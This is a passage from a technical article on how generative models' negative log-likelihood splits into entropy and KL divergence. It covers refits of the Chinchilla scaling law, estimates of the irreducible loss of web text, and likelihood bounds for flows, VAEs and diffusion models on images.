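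In the two-state chain, a model that can only learn how often 0 and 1 occur does best by forecasting 1/2 for each symbol. This forecast has a KL divergence of 0.531 bits, all of it approximation error. If a short training sample happens to contain 60% zeros, the model trained on it has an expected loss of 1.029 bits instead of 1, so its estimation error is 0.029 bits. More data would remove the estimation error, but only a model that uses the last symbol could remove the approximation error.

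The power laws are less well supported than the split. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the estimation error depends only on D, although a larger model has more parameters to estimate from the same text. Theory for much simpler networks and training methods suggested exponents of about 1/2, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove a related result for an artificial source. An infinitely wide random neural network labels inputs with 0 or 1, and a learner tries to predict the labels with a network of width n after seeing up to T examples. The learner's average KL divergence is at most

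I(F; F̃)/T + KL(source‖F̃)

where F is the source's network and F̃ is its finite approximation. I(F; F̃) is the information the learner has to acquire about the approximation. In their example the estimation term shrinks roughly as 1/T and grows only logarithmically with n, and the approximation term shrinks as 1/n. This gives some support to the assumption that the estimation error hardly depends on model size. Minimising the bound also makes parameters and data grow in equal proportion, up to logarithmic factors, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. But it is an upper bound for an ideal Bayesian learner, and its exponents are close to 1, so it supports the shape of the split rather than the fitted numbers.

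Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law that adds the larger of the two errors, rather than their sum, to the entropy. When developers divide compute optimally, the two errors stay in a fixed ratio, so their sum and their maximum differ only by a constant factor. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two laws using training runs near the optimal division.

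In *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning*, Kim (2026) splits the estimation error further, into a systematic part and a part that varies between training sets. For exponential families, which include many simple statistical models, the split is exact and both parts are non-negative. This guarantee doesn't carry over to most modern deep generative models, which aren't exponential families. In models with hidden variables, the systematic part can be negative, because an average of several trained models may fit the data better than the best single model of that kind.

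### One model under four sets of constants

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, with losses in nats per token. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Their sum, the reducible loss, is about 0.25 nats per token.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. Without access to the original losses, they recovered data for 240 runs from the position and colour of points on a chart in the original paper, which gave the losses to within about 0.01. The published law fitted these points badly. One reason was that the published β had been rounded from 0.2849, the value in the paper's source files. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that they had averaged the fitting errors over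 the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values.

The table applies four sets of constants to the same model. All terms are in nats per token, and sums can differ in the last digit because of rounding.

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
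| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.92 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Refit including five outliers | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 2.01 |

If E is the entropy, the model's perplexity is 1.28 times that of the text itself under the printed constants and 1.17 times under the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues left five outliers out of their main fit, all runs with very little data for their size and unusually high losses. Including them lowers the estimated reducible loss to half the original figure. Even without them, the standard error of E is 0.03, about a fifth of the estimated reducible loss.

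The size term is nearly the same in every row, but the fits differ in how they split the rest of the loss between the data term and the constant E. A small β makes the data term fall slowly, so more of it remains at 1.4 trillion tokens and E has to be lower. As β rises from 0.28 to 0.37 to 0.45, E rises from 1.69 to 1.82 to 1.89.

There is good independent evidence for the refit. At the optimal division of compute, shifting a little of it from parameters to data should leave the loss unchanged, which requires

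αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sides are both 0.028 under the refit. Under the unrounded original constants, they are 0.029 and 0.041, which implies that the model needed more data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the optimal ratio under the original constants is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The model was trained with 20. The original paper's two other methods supported that ratio, and the refit also gives about 20.

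E does not appear in this condition, so a developer can choose a model's size without knowing the entropy of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so the ratio is nearly constant when the exponents are nearly equal. Agreement on the best ratio therefore supports the fitted exponents, but it supports the value of E only indirectly and is not evidence for or against E being an entropy.

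E is also the law's most extreme extrapolation, since it is the predicted loss at unlimited model size and data. The unrounded original and the refit already differ by 0.05 nats in their predictions for the 70-billion-parameter model, because that model used roughly 60 times as much compute as the largest runs behind the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its forecasts for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) compares the law with a formula that couples the effects of size and data. When both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, they did about equally well on distant runs, but when they were fitted to a reduced set, the Chinchilla law's error was six times larger.

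The constant also depends on the data set and tokenizer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same law to losses on C4, a collection of web pages, with α and β forced to be equal, and reports a constant of about 1.87. The difference from 1.82 may reflect a difference in entropy, but analyzing the same data in different ways can also produce a difference this large.

### A floor for recent web text

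Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss in nats per byte so they could compare models with different tokenizers. They tested the models on 96 documents from an August 2026 web crawl, most of them too recent to be in the training data. Each model predicted up to about a thousand tokens of each document.

They used four families of openly released models, Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi, and treated DataDecide models trained on two data sets as separate families. Because all the models were tested on the same text, they fitted a single shared floor and a separate power law for each family. For each candidate floor, they refitted the power laws to the loss above it and recorded the error. The best floor was 0.317 nats per byte. Floors between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted almost as well, with squared errors at most 26% above the minimum.

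By Gibbs' inequality, the entropy cannot exceed the 0.334 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a large open model, scored on the same text. This narrows the range to 0.260–0.334. The table shows the KL divergence this range implies for four models, in nats per byte.

| Model | Loss | KL if the floor is 0.260 | KL if 0.317 | KL if 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.654 | 0.597 | 0.581 |
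| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.395 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0 |

The choice of floor hardly affects the estimated KL divergence for the tiny Pythia model, but for the best model the KL divergence could be anything from zero to 22% of the loss. The better a model is, the less precisely a fitted floor determines its remaining error.

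Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe the range as a sensitivity test rather than a full confidence interval. The range depends on the assumption that the loss above the floor is a sum of power laws in model size, and it leaves out a separate term for the error due to limited data. The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and for that much data the refitted Chinchilla law gives a term of 0.13 nats per token, or very roughly 0.03 nats per byte. Increasing model size would not remove this error, so the error could raise the shared floor above the entropy.

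They made a separate estimate for small Transformers they had trained themselves, which read text one byte at a time and see at most the previous 512 bytes. The test text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They extrapolated the losses of large public models under the same context limit and got a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638. If 0.593 is right, about 7% of Kimi's loss is KL divergence.

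The small models' losses barely help to choose between these values. The researchers repeatedly left out one of six model sizes and predicted its losses from those of the other five. The typical error was 0.0290 bits per byte with the floor at 0.593, 0.0303 with the floor at 0.638, and 0.0304 when the floor was fitted too.

For one comparison on C4, they also used a floor of 0.437 nats per byte from an earlier fit. Two large open models have since scored below it on the same documents, DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.430 and GLM-4.5-Base at 0.417. Either the floor was above the entropy, or the models had memorised some of the test pages, which date from 2019.

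### What disagreement between models reveals

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much of a model's KL divergence one can detect by comparing it with similar models. They took groups of models, usually ones that differed only in the random choices made during training, and combined the forecasts of each group. To do this they took the geometric mean of the probabilities for each token and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The average KL divergence of the group then splits into two parts:

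average loss − E = (average loss − combined loss) + (combined loss − E)

The first bracket is the **visible** part, which combining the models removes. It is zero if the models all make the same forecasts. The second bracket is the **invisible** part, the KL divergence that remains for the combined forecast.

The visible part can be nearly all of the KL divergence. If one model of the two-state chain gives a repeat a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.95, their average KL divergence is 0.0414 bits. Their combined forecast is 0.897, very close to the true 0.9, so 0.0413 of the 0.0414 bits are visible. Two models that both give every symbol a probability of 1/2 have a much larger KL divergence, 0.531 bits each, but all of it is invisible because their forecasts are identical.

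The visible part is the difference between two losses on the same text, so E cancels. It is also a lower bound on the average KL divergence, because the combined loss cannot be below the entropy. For the three largest Delphi models, which have 9.7 billion parameters each, combining the forecasts lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, so their average KL divergence is at least 0.011. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, gives a better bound. Its loss on this text is 0.334, so the Delphi models' KL divergence is at least about 0.11.

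Both parts fell approximately as power laws in the number of parameters, but the visible part fell more slowly in all six sets of models. Before fitting, the researchers scaled up the visible part to estimate its value for a very large group. The exponents below for the invisible part assume a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, and their ranges come from varying the floor between 0.260 and 0.334.

| Models | Exponent, invisible part | Exponent, visible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters | Share rises with size if the floor is above |
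|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.285 | 0.200 | 19% (12–23%) | 0.190 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.240 | 0.162 | 17% (10–20%) | 0.201 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.256 | 0.152 | 19% (11–23%) | 0.172 |
| Pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.276 | 0.118 | 33% (17–42%) | 0.144 |
| Delphi | 0.326 | 0.200 | 20% (11–25%) | 0.204 |
| Byte-level models | 0.170 | 0.082 | 13% (11–14%) | Any floor |

These exponents mean that making a Delphi model ten times larger reduces its invisible KL divergence by 53% but its visible KL divergence by only 37%. The share of the error visible through disagreement therefore grows with model size, but it is still only 9% to 14% for the largest Delphi models, depending on the floor.

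The measured decline in disagreement with model size doesn't depend on E, so an error in E wouldn't change it. Nor would it change the finding that models disagree less when they share more of their training before continuing separately. According to the fitted curve, sharing half of the training removes about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent models. Comparisons between a group of models and one larger model don't use E either. At equal total size or training compute, most groups had a higher loss than the larger model.

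The visible share grows with model size unless the floor E is below about 0.20, which is well outside the estimated range (see the last column of the table). A lower floor adds the same amount to every model's KL divergence, so the total falls by a smaller proportion as models grow. If the floor were zero, the visible share would shrink as the public models grew. The size of the share and its projection to a trillion parameters are much less certain than its growth.

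Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also checked the trend by using a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the true probabilities. The visible share again rose overall with model size in every family, but how large the share was depended on which stronger model they chose.

The fits also don't determine which quantity follows a power law. If the whole KL divergence fell as a steeper power law than its visible part, the visible part would eventually exceed the whole, which is impossible. If the visible and invisible parts each follow their own power law, their sum generally doesn't follow one. The two versions predicted the losses of models left out of the fits about equally well, so a good fit over the measured range doesn't show what happens beyond it.

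### A decomposition based on ranks

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, propose a different split. (They are not the team that studied 32×32 images.) For each token in a test text, they count how many other tokens the model considered more probable than the right one. Let p_e be the share of tokens with a count of e, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to these tokens. The Q_e need not add up to 1, so let C be their sum and q_e = Q_e/C. The average NLL of the tokens with a count of e is −log Q_e, so the loss is −Σ p_e log Q_e, which equals

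H(p_e) + KL(p_e‖q_e) − log C

Yan and colleagues call these terms error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence. The formula is exact. It looks like entropy plus KL divergence with a correction, but p_e describes the model's ranking errors, not the source of the text. The KL term compares how often the right token has each rank with the probabilities the model gives it at that rank.

Self-alignment can be above zero even in a perfect model, whose true KL divergence is zero. Take the source whose next symbol is certain 80% of the time and a coin toss the other 20%, and let the coin be very slightly biased so that the model always ranks the same side first. A perfect model has a loss of 0.2 bits, all of it entropy. In the new split, that loss is an error-entropy of 0.469 bits plus a self-alignment of 0.243 minus a confidence of 0.512.

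Error-entropy is the upper bound from Shannon's guessing game, with the model as the guesser. The count e is the number of wrong guesses before the right one, so if there are no ties, error-entropy is at least the entropy of the next token given its context. It includes all of the text's entropy and some of the model's error.

Yan and colleagues measured the terms for 32 models, from 14 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia, C4 and computer code from GitHub. They fitted a straight line to each term against model size, with both on logarithmic scales. Across all the models, the line explained 86%, 90% and 72% of the variation in error-entropy on the three datasets, compared with 84%, 87% and 67% for the loss. It explained at most 36% for self-alignment and 5% for confidence. They concluded that only error-entropy truly scales.

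They use this to explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, so the terms that don't scale matter more as models grow. But the standard law already predicts such a slowdown, because it includes a constant that makes up a growing share of the loss as the loss falls. The straight-line fits have no constant, so they compare error-entropy only with a version of the scaling law that omits it.

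The fits do not show that error-entropy can fall without limit. Error-entropy is at least as high as the entropy of the text, so it could follow a power law with no constant all the way to zero only if the text were completely predictable. If text has positive entropy, its curve must also level off. The evidence that error-entropy scales better than the loss is also modest. Within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the loss fitted a power law slightly better than error-entropy did on C4, and within the Qwen family, self-alignment on Wikipedia also followed a power law closely. The fits across all models mix tokenizers, which makes losses per token hard to compare.

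The rank-based split may still be a useful description of how models improve. For example, changing the temperature changes the loss but not the rankings. However, the split doesn't undermine the reading of the loss as entropy plus KL divergence, which holds for every model. The doubtful step in the standard reading is identifying E with the entropy, which the split doesn't test.

### A constant that is not an entropy

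A scaling-law fit can require a constant term even when the lowest possible loss is zero. This happened with sparse autoencoders, possibly because they learned some components so slowly that the remaining loss looked like a nonzero minimum.

The same thing could happen with text. Suppose 0.2 nats of the refitted constant of 1.82 came from regularities that Transformers learn with an exponent of only 0.02. Between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the range of the original experiments, this part of the loss would fall by about 0.02 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart only to within about 0.01, and small changes in the other constants could account for much of the decline. The law would fit about as well as before, but the entropy would be 1.62 nats per token, and the 70-billion-parameter model's KL divergence would be about 0.35 nats instead of 0.16. Making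 the model a thousand times larger would remove only 13% of this part of the loss, so discovering that it was not entropy would probably require a different kind of model.

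## Pixels modelled as continuous values

Unlike the models of Henighan and colleagues, many image models treat colour values as real numbers, so the probability of any exact value is zero. For example, if every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of drawing exactly 0.3 is zero. These models give a density instead, which is the probability of landing in a very small interval divided by the interval's width. A density can be greater than 1, so its NLL can be negative.

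### Differential entropy and the choice of units

When p and q are densities, integrals replace the sums:

Differential entropy: h(p) = ∫ p(x) · [−log p(x)] dx

KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

**E_p[−log q(x)] = h(p) + KL(p‖q)**

Gibbs' inequality still holds, so the lowest possible expected NLL is the differential entropy h(p). But h(p) is no longer the number of bits needed to store the data, and it can be negative. A uniform source on an interval of width w has density 1/w, so h(p) = log₂ w. That is 8 bits for a width of 256, zero for a width of 1 and −2 bits for a width of 1/4.

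Suppose a colour value on a scale from 0 to 256 follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The model has the right mean but a standard deviation of 20. The table shows what happens when we change the scale.

| Scale | Source's standard deviation | Differential entropy (bits) | KL (bits) | Expected NLL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 256 | 10 | 5.37 | 0.46 | 5.83 |
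| −1 to 1 | 0.078 | −1.63 | 0.46 | −1.17 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.039 | −2.63 | 0.46 | −2.17 |

Dividing the values by 128 multiplies both densities by 128, which lowers the differential entropy and the NLL by 7 bits each. The ratio p/q stays the same, so the KL divergence does too. An NLL of zero therefore has no special meaning for a density model. Papers that rescale pixels to between −1 and 1 have to add the 7 bits back to report bits per dimension, and the formula in *StAD* (2026) includes an offset for this.

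The KL divergence is unchanged under any smooth, reversible transformation, because both densities change by the same factor at each point. The NLL can shift, and if the factor varies from point to point, the shift depends on the data. *Random Projection Flows for Efficient Manifold Density Estimation* (2025) compares models after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near black and near white. One model has an NLL of 1,313 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and −3,049 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The digits consist mostly of black pixels, where the stretching lowers the density and raises the NLL, so the gap doesn't mean that the model is better at photographs. *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) warns that such scores are not directly comparable between methods and uses bits per dimension instead.

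Transformations that preserve volume don't change the NLL. In *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) use one such transformation, a wavelet transform, to split each image into a coarse version and successive layers of detail. The NLL of the wavelet coefficients is therefore also the NLL of the pixels.

Normalizing flows use the same rule to define a model. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into Gaussian noise. The density of the image is the density of that noise multiplied by the factor by which f stretches volume near the image:

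q(x) = q₀(f(x)) · |det f′(x)|

### Narrow spikes on the integers

Image files store colour values as whole numbers, so a density model can lower its NLL by putting narrow spikes of density on those numbers. Suppose a model puts a spike of width w on each of the 256 integers and gives each spike equal probability. Its density at each integer is 1/(256w), so its NLL is 8 + log₂ w bits per colour value. With w = 1 the NLL is 8 bits. With w = 1/1,000 it is −1.97 bits, and with w = 1/1,000,000 it is −11.93 bits.

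This model has learned only that colour values are integers, yet its score can be arbitrarily low. Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem, because their colour values are integers too. Brian Keng gives an even simpler example in *A Note on Using Log-Likelihood for Generative Models*. The Gaussian that best fits a single data point is infinitely narrow and has infinite density at that point.

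*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) traces the problem to the entropy term. Integer data have a differential entropy of minus infinity, so the NLL has no lower bound. The KL divergence from the integers to any density model is plus infinity, because the model assigns the integers zero total probability. If the NLL is finite, the identity would equate it to minus infinity plus infinity, which is undefined.

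### Adding noise

The usual remedy is to add random noise to every colour value, which researchers call dequantization. Let P(x) be the true probability of an integer image x with D colour values, and let u be D independent random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The model gives a density q to the noisy image x + u. Theis and colleagues define

Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du

where the integral runs over all possible values of the noise. Q(x) is the probability that an image drawn from the model becomes x when every colour value is rounded down. Jensen's inequality applies because −log is a convex function, so the average of −log q is at least −log of the average of q. Therefore

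Σ P(x) ∫ −log q(x + u) du ≥ Σ P(x) · [−log Q(x)]

The left side is the density model's expected NLL on noisy images. The right side is the expected NLL of an ordinary probability model on the original integer images, and it can't be lower than their entropy. The score on noisy images is therefore an upper bound on a meaningful score. The model with spikes of width 1/1,000 now has an infinite expected NLL, because 99.9% of the noisy values fall between its spikes, where its density is zero.

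We can also write down exactly what the inequality leaves out. The density q(x + u) is Q(x) times q(u | x), the model's density for the noise given the integers. The noise has a density of 1, so

E[−log q(x + u)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q) + E[KL(uniform‖q(u | x))]

The last term is the amount that the model's errors about the noise add to the expected negative log-likelihood. Suppose a model gets the probabilities of the integers exactly right, but within each unit interval its density is three times as high in the lower half as in the upper half. This adds about 0.21 bits per colour value, although KL(P‖Q) is zero.

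The noise has to fill the whole space between neighbouring integers. If it were only half as wide, the differential entropy would be 1 bit per colour value lower than H(P), and models could score below the entropy of the integer images.

Uniform noise creates a density that is flat within each unit cube and jumps at the edges, which is awkward for a smooth network to imitate. *Flow++* (2019) replaced it with noise from a second network that chooses a distribution r(u | x) for each image. The bound becomes

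−log Q(x) ≤ E_r[−log q(x + u) + log r(u | x)]

and the difference between the two sides is KL(r(u | x)‖q(u | x)). The noise can now adapt to the shapes that the model produces easily, which reduces this term. The noise network can't cheat by concentrating the noise on one point, because log r would then become very large. Learned noise doesn't change the entropy of the integer images.

*Flow++* scored 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes it as the best non-autoregressive model of its time. The review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) reports that learned noise contributed more to this result than any other design change. The score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from a tighter bound and how much from a lower KL(P‖Q), because the noise also affects how the main network trains.

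A model can avoid added noise by assigning probabilities to the integers directly. Keng describes two ways to do this. A network can output 256 separate probabilities for each colour value, but it then has to learn from data that 100 is close to 101. It can also output a smooth density and integrate it over the interval around each integer. *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) compares several output distributions for integers and reports a best score of 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. A distribution that predicts the binary digits of each value scored 8.02, slightly worse than the 8 bits a model would score by giving all 256 values equal probability.

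### Data on a lower-dimensional surface

Integers are one case of a more general problem. Suppose a source produces points (x, x) in a plane, with x uniform between 0 and 1. These points lie on a line, which has no area, so the source has no density in the plane. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a strip of width w around the line has an NLL of about log₂ w + 0.5 bits, which falls without limit as the strip narrows. The differential entropy is again minus infinity, and the KL divergence to any density model is infinite.

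We could instead measure density per unit of length along the line. The identity would then hold for models whose outputs lie on the same line. But a model that produced the points (x, x + 0.01) would never produce any point the source could produce, so its KL divergence would be infinite even though its outputs were only slightly off.

Some image models have this problem themselves. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and a second network is trained to tell the generator's images from real ones. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) tested GANs that turned 10 or 50 random numbers into images of 784 pixels. The outputs of such a generator form a surface of at most 50 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so the density at any image is either zero or infinite.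 To get a finite score, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the generator's output. The score then measures the generator and the noise together, and it changes with the amount of noise.

Adding unit-width noise to integer images solves this problem for the data, because the noise fills the full space around each image. It can still be difficult for a network to learn such a narrow distribution. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, trained a flow called TarFlow on images with uniform noise and got an excellent likelihood, but numerical problems kept them from generating sensible images with this kind of noise. They suspect that squeezing all of Gaussian space into such thin regions makes the transformation unstable. For generating images they trained other versions with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation was over 20 times larger.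 (Likelihood and image quality can come apart for other reasons too.)

### Models that report only a bound

A variational autoencoder (VAE) first draws a hidden list of numbers z from a simple distribution q(z), then produces an image from q(x | z). The probability of an image is an integral over every z that could have produced it:

q(x) = ∫ q(z) q(x | z) dz

This integral is usually too hard to compute. A VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which looks at an image and gives a distribution r(z | x) over the values of z that might have produced it. The reported loss is

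L(x) = E_r[−log q(x | z) + log r(z | x) − log q(z)]

By the rules of probability, q(z) q(x | z) = q(x) q(z | x), where q(z | x) is the correct distribution of z given the image. Substituting this gives

L(x) = −log q(x) + KL(r(z | x)‖q(z | x))

Averaging over the source and applying the identity to the first term gives

**reported loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q) + E[KL(r(z | x)‖q(z | x))]**

The last term is the inference gap, which measures the encoder's error. For continuous data, h(p) replaces H(p). The formula for added noise has the same form, with the noise u as the hidden variable.

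The inference gap can be large even if the model is perfect. Suppose a source emits A or B with equal probability. The model tosses a hidden fair coin and emits A with probability 0.9 after heads and B with probability 0.9 after tails. Overall, it produces A and B equally often, so its KL divergence is zero and its true NLL is 1 bit. When the model emits A, the coin has landed heads 90% of the time. If the encoder always assigns probability 0.5 to heads, the reported loss is 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 is inference gap.

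This makes comparing two models on the same test set less reliable. Subtracting one loss from the other still removes the entropy, but the result now includes the difference between the two inference gaps, so a model with a worse KL divergence can have the better reported loss. For example, *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) lowers a VAE's reported loss on CIFAR-10 from 2.51 to 2.43 bits per dimension, or by about 246 bits per image, by using a better method to infer z. Some of this improvement may come from a smaller gap, and some may come from a lower KL divergence, because the method is also used in training.

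### Measuring the inference gap

In 2016, Wu and colleagues measured how loose such bounds were by estimating q(x) with annealed importance sampling. For each test image, they drew random values of z from q(z) and moved them gradually towards values that could have produced the image. They did this through 10,000 intermediate distributions proportional to q(z) q(x | z)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1. At each step they multiplied a weight by the ratio of the new density to the old one. The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of q(x). Its logarithm tends to be too low, again by Jensen's inequality, so the estimated NLL is also an upper bound on average, but a much tighter one.

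They checked the method on images generated by the models, for which the true z was known. Running the procedure backwards from that z gives a bound on the other side. For both VAEs, the two bounds were less than 2 nats apart.

The table shows their results for 1,000 MNIST test images. The encoder's bound is the importance-weighted one, which averages over many values of z and is tighter than the usual VAE loss.

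| VAE | NLL from the encoder's bound (nats) | NLL from annealed sampling (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hidden numbers | −486 | −705 | 219 |
| 50 hidden numbers | −826 | −991 | 165 |

The encoder's bound overstated the larger model's advantage as 340 nats instead of 286. Kernel density estimation, a cruder method, ranked the smaller model first. For a model of black-and-white digits, which doesn't use densities, the encoder's bound was only about 1 nat too high.

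After about 200 passes through the training data, the larger VAE's bound on new images began to get worse, while the estimate from annealed sampling stayed about the same. The encoder was overfitting more than the decoder, which the reported loss alone could not have shown.

These scores are strongly negative because the pixels are on a scale from 0 to 1. On the integer scale, −991 nats is about 6.2 bits per pixel, compared with 8 bits for a uniform guess. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel the same amount of Gaussian noise to compare VAEs with GANs. A VAE that could vary the noise scored −2,200 nats or better, which is below 4 bits per pixel.

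### Bounds for diffusion models

A diffusion model uses a network trained to reverse a fixed process, which adds Gaussian noise to an image in steps until almost nothing of the image remains. The noisy versions of the image serve as z and the fixed process replaces the encoder, so the formula with the inference gap applies here too. The gap is zero only if the model's distribution over the noisy versions, given the final image, matches that of the fixed process.

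The standard bound is the sum of a term for the denoising steps, a term for recovering the exact integers from the least noisy version, and a usually tiny term for the image information left at the end of the noising process. In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) report these terms for CIFAR-10 models with two amounts of starting noise. If pixels are scaled to run from −1 to 1, the smaller amount is about 0.17 times the distance between neighbouring pixel values, and the larger is about 1.65 times that distance.

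| Starting noise | Denoising (bits per dimension) | Recovering the integers | Standard bound | Shen and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 levels | 2.78 | 0.01 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| 1.65 levels | 1.27 | 2.72 | 3.99 | 2.51 |

Shen and colleagues derived their own bound, which has no separate term for recovering the integers. They argue that the standard term is too high because it recovers each colour value separately and ignores its neighbours. This criticism is fair, but their derivation drops a remainder that is negligible only when the starting noise is small. For integer data, noise wider than the distance between integers is too large to meet that condition. Their score keeps improving as the noise grows, down to 2.31 in a setting that they acknowledge violates the theory's conditions. Their headline score of 2.50 is therefore not a secure upper bound on the NLL of the integer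 pixels.

They also report losslessly compressing CIFAR-10 to 2.57 bits per dimension. A working code of that length would be strong evidence for a low NLL. However, the coding method they name normally needs about as many bits as the standard bound, and their lowest figure for that bound is 2.69, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

One can also turn a trained diffusion model into a deterministic, reversible process and calculate its density as one would for a flow. Li, Basri and Kluger note that this gives an unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood instead of a bound. If noise was added to the pixels, the result is still only a bound for the original integer values, and the calculation also has errors. *StAD* uses a faster approximation whose average score differs from that of the usual method by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on small ImageNet images, and the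 second difference is as large as many published improvements.

Diffusion models can also treat pixels as discrete. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) represents each colour value as one of 256 tokens and compares three ways of corrupting the tokens (Gaussian noise, masking and random replacement), using the same network and training procedure for each. Gaussian noise gave the best likelihood on CIFAR-10, while masking was best for text.

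### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table lists some of the best recent scores on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels. TarFlow dates from December 2024, but its paper appeared at a 2025 conference.

| Model | CIFAR-10 (bits per dimension) | ImageNet 64×64 (bits per dimension) | Type of score | Treatment of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet diffusion (Li, Basri and Kluger) | 2.35 | 2.95 | Variational bound | Wavelet transform |
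| VAE with better inference (*Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling*) | 2.43 | – | Variational bound | Probabilities for integers, as is usual for this type of VAE |
| Diffusion with larger starting noise (Shen and colleagues) | 2.50 | 2.91 | Their own bound, not secure for integers | Gaussian noise |
| TarFlow (Zhai and colleagues) | – | 2.99 | Exact for noisy pixels, a bound for integers | Uniform noise |

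Scores on ImageNet have improved substantially. Glow, an earlier flow, scored 3.81 bits per dimension in 2018, and a leading diffusion model scored 3.40 in 2021. TarFlow's score is 0.41 lower than the diffusion model's, a difference of about 5,000 bits per image. The newest models differ by much less, and their scores are different kinds of bound, so the table doesn't show which has the lowest KL divergence.

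Two data sets with the same name can have different entropies. Two versions of ImageNet at 32×32 pixels are in use, and their images were shrunk in different ways. Shen and colleagues list one modelling method that scored 3.69 bits per dimension on the older version and 3.44 on the newer one. That difference of 0.25 is larger than most gaps between models in the table, and it may be mainly a difference in entropy.

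If the score of 2.35 is a valid bound, CIFAR-10 images have an entropy of at most 2.35 bits per colour value. Henighan and colleagues' fitted constant for 32×32 web images was 2.21 nats, or about 3.19 bits. The two figures are compatible because they come from different sets of images. Testing the fitted constant directly would require a newer model's score on the original web images.

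## Good likelihood with bad output, and the reverse

People mostly judge a generative model by its output, but the NLL depends only on the probabilities the model gives to real items. A model with a good NLL can therefore produce rubbish, and a model that produces convincing images can have a terrible NLL.

### A model that produces 99% noise

Theis and colleagues show how this can happen with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good image model g and a second model n that produces only random noise. To make an image, a mixture of the two uses g with probability 1% and n with probability 99%:

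q(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)

On average, 99 of every 100 images from this mixture are noise. But q(x) is never less than 0.01 g(x), so for every image

−log q(x) ≤ −log g(x) + log 100

The mixture's NLL is therefore at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's. For a 32×32 colour image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Published scores usually have two decimal places, so they would rarely show the difference.

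The penalty is small because the mixture chooses between g and n only once per image. If it chose again for every colour value, its score would be close to that of pure noise.

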